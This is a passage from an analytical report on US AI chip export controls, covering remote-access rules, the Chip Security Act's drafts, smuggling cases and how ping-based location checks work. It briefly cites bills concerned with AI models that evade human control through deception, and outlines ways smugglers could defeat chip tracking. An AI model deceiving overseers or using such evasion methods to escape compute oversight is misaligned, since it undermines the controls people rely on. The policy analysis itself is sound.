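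The guidance concerns exports of chips and doesn't mention rental. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia that could not buy a cluster without a licence could still rent one from a Malaysian company. BIS had an indirect way to discourage such rentals. In May 2025 it warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List if they trained models for Chinese clients and those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS could list even a company that had broken no export rule.

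Without waiting for the Senate, BIS went further in November 2026 with a rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The Remote Access Security Act would give such a rule a firmer legal basis. Even then, a later administration could withdraw the rule, because the Act permits BIS to control remote access but does not require it to.

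### Three customers for the same cluster

Suppose an American cloud company owns a cluster in Texas. Three customers want to rent it in turn: an American start-up, a Malaysian-owned firm in Kuala Lumpur, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city. Each plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | American start-up | Malaysian firm | Chinese-owned subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's plan, 2023 | Checked; reported if high-risk | Checked; reported if high-risk | Checked; probably reported because of its parent |
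| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Not covered | Identity checked; training reported if the model meets the definition | Same as the Malaysian firm |
| House bill, 2026 | Not covered | May need a licence if BIS writes a rule | May need a licence if BIS writes a rule |
| Senate bill, 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | May need a licence if BIS writes a rule |
| BIS guidance, May 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Seller needs a licence to export chips to it; rental not covered |

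Under Egan and Heim's plan, the cloud company might well have reported all three in 2023. The planned run was more than five times the outside estimate for GPT-4, so it would have counted as an unusually large request. None of the later measures would apply to the start-up, even if it were training the kind of model the Senate bill describes, one that evades human control through deception.

If the cluster were in a Malaysian-owned data centre instead, the 2024 proposal would apply to the owner only if it resold an American company's service. The Remote Access Security Act could still apply, because American export jurisdiction extends to the chips even when they are abroad. The later bills therefore cover fewer kinds of customer than Egan and Heim's plan, but many more data centres.

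### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Customer checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They argue that their own scheme would affect only a few customers of large cloud companies, and that a customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually has to negotiate with a sales team anyway. This argument is convincing for a scheme with a high threshold, but much weaker for the 2024 proposal, which would have required identity checks on foreign customers who used far less compute.

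Cloud companies also promise their customers privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which prevents even the cloud company from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim expected a strong backlash against any rule that weakened this protection, so they relied on billing records and the type of cluster ordered. With only this information, a cloud company can't easily verify what a customer is doing, because training a model and running a finished one can both use thousands of chips. The House bill might push companies to look more closely, because its definition of remote access includes access that results from negligence. The Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to report within a year on how to protect privacy and reduce compliance costs for companies seeking licences.

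The commercial risk is that foreign customers will move to cloud companies elsewhere. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt similar checks, and thought the United States could ultimately withhold chips from those that refused. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, which a House bill had proposed in July 2023, because it would reduce American companies' market share and encourage China to develop its own supply. They also argued that renting out compute gives the United States more control than selling chips, since a cloud company can see how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

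Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, gave the opposing view in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Egan and Heim are right that a government can stop a rental more easily than it can recover a chip. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained, so cutting off access helps only if someone notices the problem before the training run ends.

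## The Chip Security Act: what it requires and how its text changed

An export licence records where a chip is supposed to go, but after the chip leaves the country, BIS often can't tell whether it arrived or stayed there. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report on chip licences, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

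The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require both some form of security check for advanced chips sold abroad and reports when chips may have been diverted. It would impose no duty on developers that buy and use their chips in the United States.

### The sponsors and Foster's original plan

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, supplied much of the technical argument. He worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips before he entered politics, and S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes him as the only physicist with a PhD in Congress. In early May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to track chips after their sale and to stop them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls.

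The start-up lock resembles the renewable chip licences that Fist and his co-authors proposed in 2024. Foster wanted the lock for smuggled chips, whereas Fist and his co-authors also wanted a way to stop dangerous training runs. Foster conceded that a lock would be harder to build than a tracking system, but thought it was time to discuss both with chipmakers.

On May 15, Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill, H.R. 3447. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) lists Foster and six other members as co-sponsors, making four Republicans and four Democrats including Huizenga. The co-sponsors included John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, which went to the Banking Committee. The House bill later had 30 backers, 17 Republicans and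 13 Democrats, according to Legis1, a legislative news service.

Foster's lock did not become a requirement. The May bill only told the Commerce Department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work.

### Three versions of the text

A draft substitute, which would replace the whole bill, followed on July 15, 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another substitute on March 26, 2026. Rehman's LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the main clauses of the approved text.

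| | Introduced, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 | Approved in committee, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that verifies its location | The same | A mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Are on-site audits enough? | Not mentioned | Listed as an option | Listed as an option |
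| What triggers a report | Credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or been tampered with | The same | A mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due in one year | Due in two years | Due in two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require any mechanism it finds appropriate, within two years | The same, with incentives for companies that adopt it | Commerce may require it, within two years |

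All the deadlines are upper limits, so the department could act sooner. If the department used all the time allowed, a law enacted in December 2026 would lead to the first mechanisms in December 2027 and any improved ones in December 2030.

### Covered chips and the duty to secure them

The Act would apply to the AI chips and computers in categories 3A090 and 4A090, which BIS created in October 2022, and to two related categories. The July draft would let the Commerce Secretary narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft leaves out consumer hardware. Someone who buys a graphics card for games would therefore have no obligations under it.

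The May bill required a chip to be "outfitted with" a mechanism before export, which suggests something built into the product. The July redraft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) changed the wording to "secured by", which allows measures that leave the chip unchanged. The redraft gives two examples: a periodic audit or inventory at the approved destination, and a periodic certificate from an American-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that all of its chips are accounted for. For the certificate, the Secretary would have to be satisfied that the company kept continuous and secure control of the chips. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could use this option.

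The draft also lists "ping-based" verification, in which software or firmware on the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known location. The Secretary could accept other methods that establish a chip's location "with significant confidence".

By March 2026, the main duty no longer included location verification, though pings remained on the list of options. A mechanism only had to show whether a chip had been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, so it would not have to show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to a country outside that category. The duty also applied only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives companies room to argue for doing less.

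Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 10,000 chips and an employee ships 100 of them to China. If the chips send pings, the seller could soon notice that 100 had stopped sending them. If Commerce accepted a yearly audit instead, the chips could spend most of a year in China before anyone noticed they were missing.

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, whereas nuclear inspections should be. A company that knew the inspection date could bring missing chips back for the day or show the inspector substitutes, though checking serial numbers would expose the substitutes. Under the sampling formula from Shavit's scheme, an inspector who looked for 230 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 90% chance of finding a gap if 1% of the chips were missing. The Act would allow unannounced visits of this kind but would not require them.

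One advantage audits have over pings is that they work in data centres cut off from the internet for security, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points out.

### Reports of suspected diversion

Under the May and July texts, a company with an export licence or other authorization would have to report promptly to BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location in the licence application, or with another user. It would also have to report credible information that someone had tried to disable the chip, fake its location or otherwise tamper with it.

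A company that never looked for such information would have little to report. The March text partly fixes this. If the mechanism can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, the company would have to tell BIS, after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. The reporting rule is stronger than the original in this respect, even though the deadline doubled. The value of this change depends on how often the mechanism checks, because a missed ping would prompt a report much sooner than a missed annual audit.

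### The study of further mechanisms

The first mechanisms had to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. The Commerce Department would have to complete a study before requiring anything more ambitious.

Under the May bill, this study would cover ways to prevent the unauthorised use of chips as well as their diversion. The topics included "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing. This was the bill's closest link to the proposals for monitoring training runs, since Shavit's scheme was also a way to verify workloads. The July draft narrowed the study's purpose to preventing diversion and seems to have removed workload verification and changes to stolen chips from the list of topics. The Secretary could still study any other method he or she considered appropriate.

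The department would estimate each method's cost, its effect on the chip's performance and its risk of creating new security flaws. It would also estimate how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat the method on a large scale. That last estimate is useful because a method that costs more to break than the chip is worth would deter most smugglers, even if an expert could break it.

The July draft shifted the emphasis from requirements to incentives. A company that adopted an enhanced mechanism might get its export licences faster. The draft still obliged the department to require any mechanism it found appropriate, but the March text changed "shall" to "may". A future Secretary could therefore find a stronger mechanism feasible and useful and still decline to impose it.

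### Commerce's powers, confidentiality and a way out

The July draft makes all the department's enforcement powers optional. The department may verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the information. The draft sets no fines or prison terms of its own, so the department would presumably rely on those in existing export-control law.

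Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future AI treaty. The researchers' proposals depended on such a record. But even a complete record under the Act would cover only exported chips, and treaty inspectors would also need a record of the chips in American data centres.

The July draft directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only for the enhanced mechanisms that might follow the study. The instruction does not expressly cover the first mechanisms, which would gather information about customers' locations much sooner.

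The draft also says that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a "kill switch", a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or location hardware. CSIS describes the bill as prohibiting features that could disable chips without due process. The July wording is weaker than a prohibition because it says only that the Act itself does not order such features.

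The July text would also require the Secretary to compare foreign AI chips with American ones each year. If foreign chips threatened the Act's goals, the Secretary could issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If that failed to solve the problem, the Secretary could waive any requirement of the Act after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver would protect American firms if customers turned to untracked foreign chips, but it would also let a Secretary unsympathetic to the law suspend much of it.

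### The committee vote

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. The markup record, as copied by CongressDocket, shows that the committee ordered the substitute reported "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", and *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same figure. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, in which members call out yes or no and nobody records their names.

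The two accounts probably describe different moments on the same day. According to a summary by Govly, a company that tracks government business, the committee postponed its recorded votes until later in the session. Bloomberg Law published its story that afternoon, and the story may reflect only the initial voice vote.

Huizenga had already drafted an amendment in August 2025 to attach the Act to a defence bill. After the committee vote, he tried again with the next defence bill. His House *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* opens with a study of possible mechanisms, which Commerce would begin on the day of enactment in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

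### The evidence of smuggling

The office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, a sponsor, cited the House China committee's report on DeepSeek when it announced the bill. According to The Tribune's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors*, the report concluded that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips that the United States restricts from export to China. Legis1 describes the finding more cautiously, saying that DeepSeek "appeared" to have used such chips and that shell companies may have brought them into China.

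This is the conclusion of a congressional inquiry, not a court judgment. Owning restricted chips doesn't prove smuggling, since until 2023 Nvidia could legally sell China the H800s that DeepSeek used. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites a later, more damaging Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line, which American companies could not lawfully sell to China.

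FDD Action, an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China during three months of 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risks, gives an estimate of 140,000 smuggled advanced chips for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, a plausible price.

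If all 140,000 smuggled chips were as fast as an H100 and worked together at full speed, they could complete a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. They are unlikely to end up in one cluster, but a fraction of them would be enough for a large training run, so the amount matters even if the estimate is several times too high.

In March 2026, a week before the committee vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. They had not yet proved the allegation at trial, but Bloomberg Law reported that the case gave the bill new urgency. Reuters reported in 2025 that prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people with fraud in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

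Some of the examples do not support the bill very well. The Action Fund mentions an American company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million after its chip software helped the Chinese military simulate hypersonic missiles, but location checks on AI chips would not have stopped the use of that software. FDD Action cites the TSMC chips found inside Huawei's processors, but the July draft exempts companies that, like TSMC, only fabricate chips.

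The most prominent case in late 2026 involved Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and Nvidia customer that, according to media reports, may have diverted chips to China. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He promised to keep investigating and to cooperate with any government inquiry.

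His denial concerns what Nvidia believed, so it does not establish where the chips went. Supporters of the Act were less cautious. Michael Groen titled an opinion piece *Megaspeed Proves Congress Must Act on Chip Security* (2026). The reports alone do not prove diversion, but the affair strengthens the case for better tracking even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong, because Nvidia's chief executive could not say with confidence where a customer's chips were.

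Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called AI chip smuggling to China "just a fact" and feared that his agency was catching only a small part of it, according to the Action Fund. Huang accepted this much later. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of diversion, pointing out that one Nvidia system weighed nearly two tonnes. At the December 2026 hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reported. After that, the debate was mostly about who should prevent smuggling and how.

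### Industry's objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In a letter, technology and semiconductor trade associations asked for years of further review and for proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate.

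The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this was a catch-22, because nobody could test the technology worldwide without first deploying it worldwide. It also pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. The first point is persuasive, but a prototype doesn't show how often a system covering millions of chips would raise false alarms. The committee's text addresses some of the uncertainty by letting exporters use audits, so a company that considers pings unreliable could ask Commerce to accept inspections instead.

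Foster gave a different reply in November 2026. He told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview that Newsroom America summarised, that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the safeguards. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account deserves some caution because he is a sponsor describing a private conversation, but the Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop".

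Nvidia's actions suggest it can do at least part of what the bill asks. The company had long maintained that it couldn't track chips after selling them, but in December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* that the company emphasised the software had no kill switch.

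On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Three days later, Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together.

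Nvidia's new requirement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it also lets the company argue that a law is unnecessary. Relying on Nvidia is risky because it can change its policy at any time and has a financial reason not to look too closely at large customers. A law would also cover Nvidia's competitors.

Legis1 counted 31 lobbying firms registered on the bill and named Nvidia, Intel, AMD, TSMC and Google among the organisations engaged on it. It thought the bill had avoided the kind of corporate opposition that could split its supporters. The trade associations' letter shows that this understated the opposition, although the bill lost no committee votes because of it.

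Industry may have had more effect on the text. Rehman assumes that pressure from companies, mainly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration, but he did not say which changes came from whom.

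### The case for tracking exported chips

FDD Action argues that BIS can't keep up with smuggling by hand, so companies need technology that lets them detect and report it. The group also says China depends on American chips, quoting Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If so, China has a strong incentive to smuggle, and any chip the Act keeps from being smuggled there is hard to replace.

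Foreign buyers outside China may still prefer a supplier that doesn't track its products. Huang told the senators that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and a burdensome mandate could work against that. The bill's supporters share this aim, and its text suggests that better tracking could lead to more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries.

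The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the same argument. It says that without location checks, BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which helps Chinese competitors, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. In its view, location checks would let BIS approve more sales with less risk.

None of the three texts obliges BIS to loosen its controls in return for the tracking that exporters would have to do. The July draft only calls for recommendations in reports to Congress, along with faster licensing as a possible reward for enhanced mechanisms.

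### Did the sponsors offer a safety reason?

The bill's leading supporters based their case for it on China and military power. When the committee approved the bill, Republican chair Brian Mast called it part of "winning the AI Arms Race" and described the use of AI chips on battlefields and in decisions about nuclear weapons. Moolenaar spoke of defending America's advantage and protecting jobs. He also said the bill implemented location verification, though the version the committee had just approved allowed audits instead. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's account, neither they nor Huizenga mentioned accidents or AI systems that escape human control.

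The Action Fund makes a similar public case for the bill, despite its parent organisation's concerns. It compares selling China AI chips to selling it F-35 fighters, and discusses the surveillance of Uyghurs and America's lead in computing power.

Unlike the 2024 Remote Access Security Act, the July draft of the Chip Security Act does not mention AI models that evade human control. But it lets Commerce's study consider any national security or foreign policy objective, which a future Secretary could interpret to include preventing an AI catastrophe.

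Foster came closest to giving a safety reason. In May 2025 he warned Reuters that the Chinese Communist Party or military might be using large numbers of chips to design weapons or to work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), which he called "as immediate as nuclear technology". He treated advanced AI as dangerous in itself, more than as a source of profit or prestige. But the danger he described was China getting it, and that worry would not justify overseeing an American developer.

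He may soon return to the part of his plan that the bill left out. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. If it covered chips in American data centres, it would be much closer than the Chip Security Act to the controls that researchers proposed in 2024.

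## How the location of a chip can be checked

The Chip Security Act would allow either inspections or pings to check whether an exported chip has been diverted. A ping check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the sender.

### How a ping check works

IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the basic scheme. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a key, in a protected part of each chip. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, such as an unpredictable random number. The chip uses its key to compute a digital signature for the challenge and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the answer came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took.

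The signal has to go out and back, so the calculation uses half the round-trip time:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in a fibre-optic cable. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server if the signal travelled at its speed in a vacuum, or within about 1,000 km if it travelled through fibre. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables follow indirect routes, network equipment adds delays and computing the chip's signature takes time.

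### A chip licensed for Malaysia

Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A round trip through a straight fibre would take 3 milliseconds, but real connections are slower, so the reply might take 10. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel at most 1,500 km each way in that time. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,200 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there, whatever route the signal took.

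The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Malaysia, since Jakarta is within 1,000 km of Singapore and Bangkok is within 1,500 km. Replies to several servers would narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method and notes that chips near the border of a restricted country may need unusually accurate checks. A server in Singapore can rule out China without such accuracy.

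The test needs a fast reply. Light in a vacuum would take about 14.7 milliseconds to travel 2,200 km and back, so a slower reply can't rule out mainland China with certainty. This could be a problem for a data centre in Kota Kinabalu, in Malaysian Borneo, about 1,450 km from Singapore. The round trip through fibre alone would take at least 14.5 milliseconds, so a chip there would almost certainly fail the test despite being in the right country, unless a landmark server were closer.

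The IAPS report gives a similar example with measured delays and a server in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip was at most 933 km away if the signal went by fibre. IAPS concluded that it was implausible for the chip to be in China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gave a limit of 4,848 km, so China remained possible and the chip needed investigation.

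The Tokyo result depends on the assumption that signals travel no faster than light does in fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be about 1,400 km, a range that includes parts of north-eastern China. Using a server in Tokyo itself would remove this doubt.

### Why delay makes a chip seem farther away

Anyone who controls a chip's connection can delay its reply or send it by a long route. The server then calculates a larger maximum distance, so the chip seems farther away. But no signal can travel faster than light, and the random challenge prevents the chip from preparing an answer in advance. A smuggler could use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to forward the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, but the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

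Added delays can cause errors in a system that calculates a chip's exact position. In research IAPS cites, such delays shifted a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. IAPS recommends setting a strict time limit for replies instead of calculating a position. If a reply is late, the regulator treats the chip as unverified.

Limits that are harder to cheat produce more false alarms. A test based on ordinary internet speeds gives fewer false alarms, but someone could beat it with "dark fibre", a private line that avoids the congestion and detours of public networks. Dark fibre can't beat a test based on the speed of light in fibre, though a radio or satellite link might. Nothing can beat a test based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but IAPS found in informal experiments that it might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are in the right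 place. More servers would reduce false alarms by shortening the distances.

### What the scheme needs

A ping check locates whichever device holds the chip's key, so the chip must keep that key secret. Otherwise, someone could copy the key to a device in Malaysia and have it answer the challenges while the chip worked in China. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could probably support the check after a firmware update, according to IAPS.

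The servers must also be trustworthy. An attacker who took one over could make it report false times. In one study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. IAPS therefore worries about putting servers inside a country likely to attack them. A scheme that only has to show that a chip is not in China can avoid this risk by using servers in neighbouring countries.

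Finally, each chip has to respond regularly. A missing response could mean that the chip has been smuggled, has failed, has lost its connection or is in storage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that a chip can't respond during shipping or storage, so the method can't detect diversion until some time after the chip should have started work. A rule would need a deadline for the first response and another for investigating a chip that had stopped responding.

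Chips could also regularly check that neighbouring chips are still present, according to an interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. If an employee removed 100 chips from a cluster of 10,000, the remaining chips could detect that they were missing. This check would not detect a move of the whole cluster, so it works best alongside pings to an outside server.

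The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but calls them a cheap deterrent because a large smuggling operation would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive if each chip needs a separate attack, but less so if smugglers could fake every chip's location through one software flaw or one compromised server.

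### Location, user and use

A ping check doesn't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. The chip in Kuala Lumpur would send the same 10-millisecond reply whether it was forecasting the weather or training a dangerous model, even if the customer was in Shanghai. Avellar and Grunewald treat the location, the user and the use as three separate things to verify. They suggest verifying the user through stronger know-your-customer checks, and the use by comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known business and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide.

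Location data could still give regulators a clue about large training runs. IAPS suggests that a large group of active chips in one area might indicate training, and that regulators could use the group's size to estimate roughly how big a model it could train. But regulators can't tell from location data, or from cloud billing records, whether chips are training a model or running a finished one. IAPS also says that finding such clusters would be impractical if the location were uncertain by more than several kilometres, and an ordinary ping check is usually much less precise than that.

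### Satellites, inspections and shipping records

Satellite positioning such as GPS is an alternative that can place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but the receiver needs a clear signal, and AI chips usually sit among metal racks inside large buildings. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and easy to fake. IAPS cites one demonstration of this that cost about $200, and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without setting off alarms on its instruments.

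An inspector can find the exact rack that holds a chip, but visits require staff, travel and access to private buildings. Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent the real servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works, and they suggest having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key. A ping check uses the same signature but also has to measure distance.

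Another possible check is a return request, in which BIS picks a chip by serial number and gives its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. As in a ping check, the time limit restricts how far away the chip can be. The extra work for data centres might be small, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors found that about 0.45% a year already needed physical replacement. But the embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognise a fake.

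| Method | Cost | Precision | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping check | Low per chip, once servers are in place | About 10 to 1,000 km | Copy the key, take over a server or keep the chip offline |
| Satellite positioning | Cheap receivers, but chips would need new hardware | 3 to 100 metres in good conditions | Broadcast false signals |
| On-site audit | High, because of staff and travel | The building and rack | Show dummy servers or bring chips back for an announced visit |
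| Live video inspection | Lower than a visit | The building and rack, if the video is genuine | Stage the scene or use AI-generated video |
| Return request | Shipping, storage and trained staff | Within a day or two's delivery | Send another chip with a copied serial number |
| Shipping records | Fairly low; software can read many of them | The last recorded address | Forge papers or resell through shell companies |

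Shipping records cover the period before a chip is installed, when a ping check can't work. They become less useful once a foreign reseller owns the chip, because investigators may need cooperation from the reseller's government to see the company's files. Physical trackers are another option. According to OODA Loop, a security news service, Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some server shipments that seemed likely to end up in China. Nvidia replied that it didn't install secret tracking devices in its products.

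Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods. Pings would provide continuous checks, video would follow up on some anomalies, and inspectors would visit only when the risk justified the expense. This seems the most sensible use of a small agency's staff. Audits alone, which the Chip Security Act would allow, would leave BIS without the cheapest way to decide where to send inspectors.

### Trials and cost

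According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, one demonstration of the technique on Nvidia H100s used Google Cloud servers, which suggests that a verification network could rent at least some of its machines.

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December, the month Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, that the company had privately demonstrated its own location verification software. The software uses the chip's confidential computing features, which protect data while the chip processes it, and measures the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips.

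Customers would choose whether to install the software. An honest data centre could use it to show that its chips had not moved, but a smuggler could leave it out. Nvidia decided in November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence for newer cloud companies abroad. Those that don't install it now break a condition of sale, which partly closes this gap. BIS would still have to decide whether to trust location records from servers that the seller runs.

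In 2024, IAPS estimated that a network to detect smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It would need at most several dozen servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, fifty servers would cost about $0.4 million to $1.1 million over three years, which roughly matches the IAPS estimate.

Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher estimate, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. The annual cost corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, the assumptions that Transformer attributes to IAPS. The larger network would have more servers near places where diversion is likely. Even at the top of this range, a network covering a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip a year, which is very little for a product that sells for tens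 of thousands of dollars.

Investigating false alarms could cost more than the servers, and the server estimates don't include that work. If one chip in a thousand failed each weekly check for an innocent reason, a million chips would raise 1,000 false alarms a week. Many would come from the same data centre after a network fault, so an investigator could clear them together.

The most recent evidence on whether a chip's location can be checked comes from an *MIT Technology Review* article of November 12, 2026, *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. It relies mainly on Foster's account of his private talks with the company. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine considered what Nvidia told him to go further than anything the company had said in public. Foster had not asked why Nvidia wasn't already using tracking tools voluntarily.

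The magazine Bot Mutiny asked Nvidia in October whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. Its article *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes the company's reply that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion of controlled US products". This reply is about the amount of smuggling and doesn't address whether the software could detect it. The article also cites a September publication by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, which found pings to be the most cost-effective of the Chip Security Act's options.

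### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way past a device's normal security. The regulator's quoted statement didn't mention any test of an H20.

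Nvidia denied the charge. It published its fullest answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese in early August, and addressed it to American policymakers as well. In it, David Reber Jr. argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A thief who learned to use it might be able to disable hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and anything else that depended on the chips. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, while good security has several layers so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system.

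Reber's example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could obtain the keys and read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and Reber wrote that the mere existence of the backdoor had reduced public confidence in the chip.

In the post, Reber objected to controls that could disable a chip without its owner's knowledge and consent. He accepted optional software that the owner controls, comparing it to a phone's "find my phone" feature. The location software that Nvidia showed privately later that year fits this description. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* interpreted the post more broadly, as a plea against hardware tracking too.

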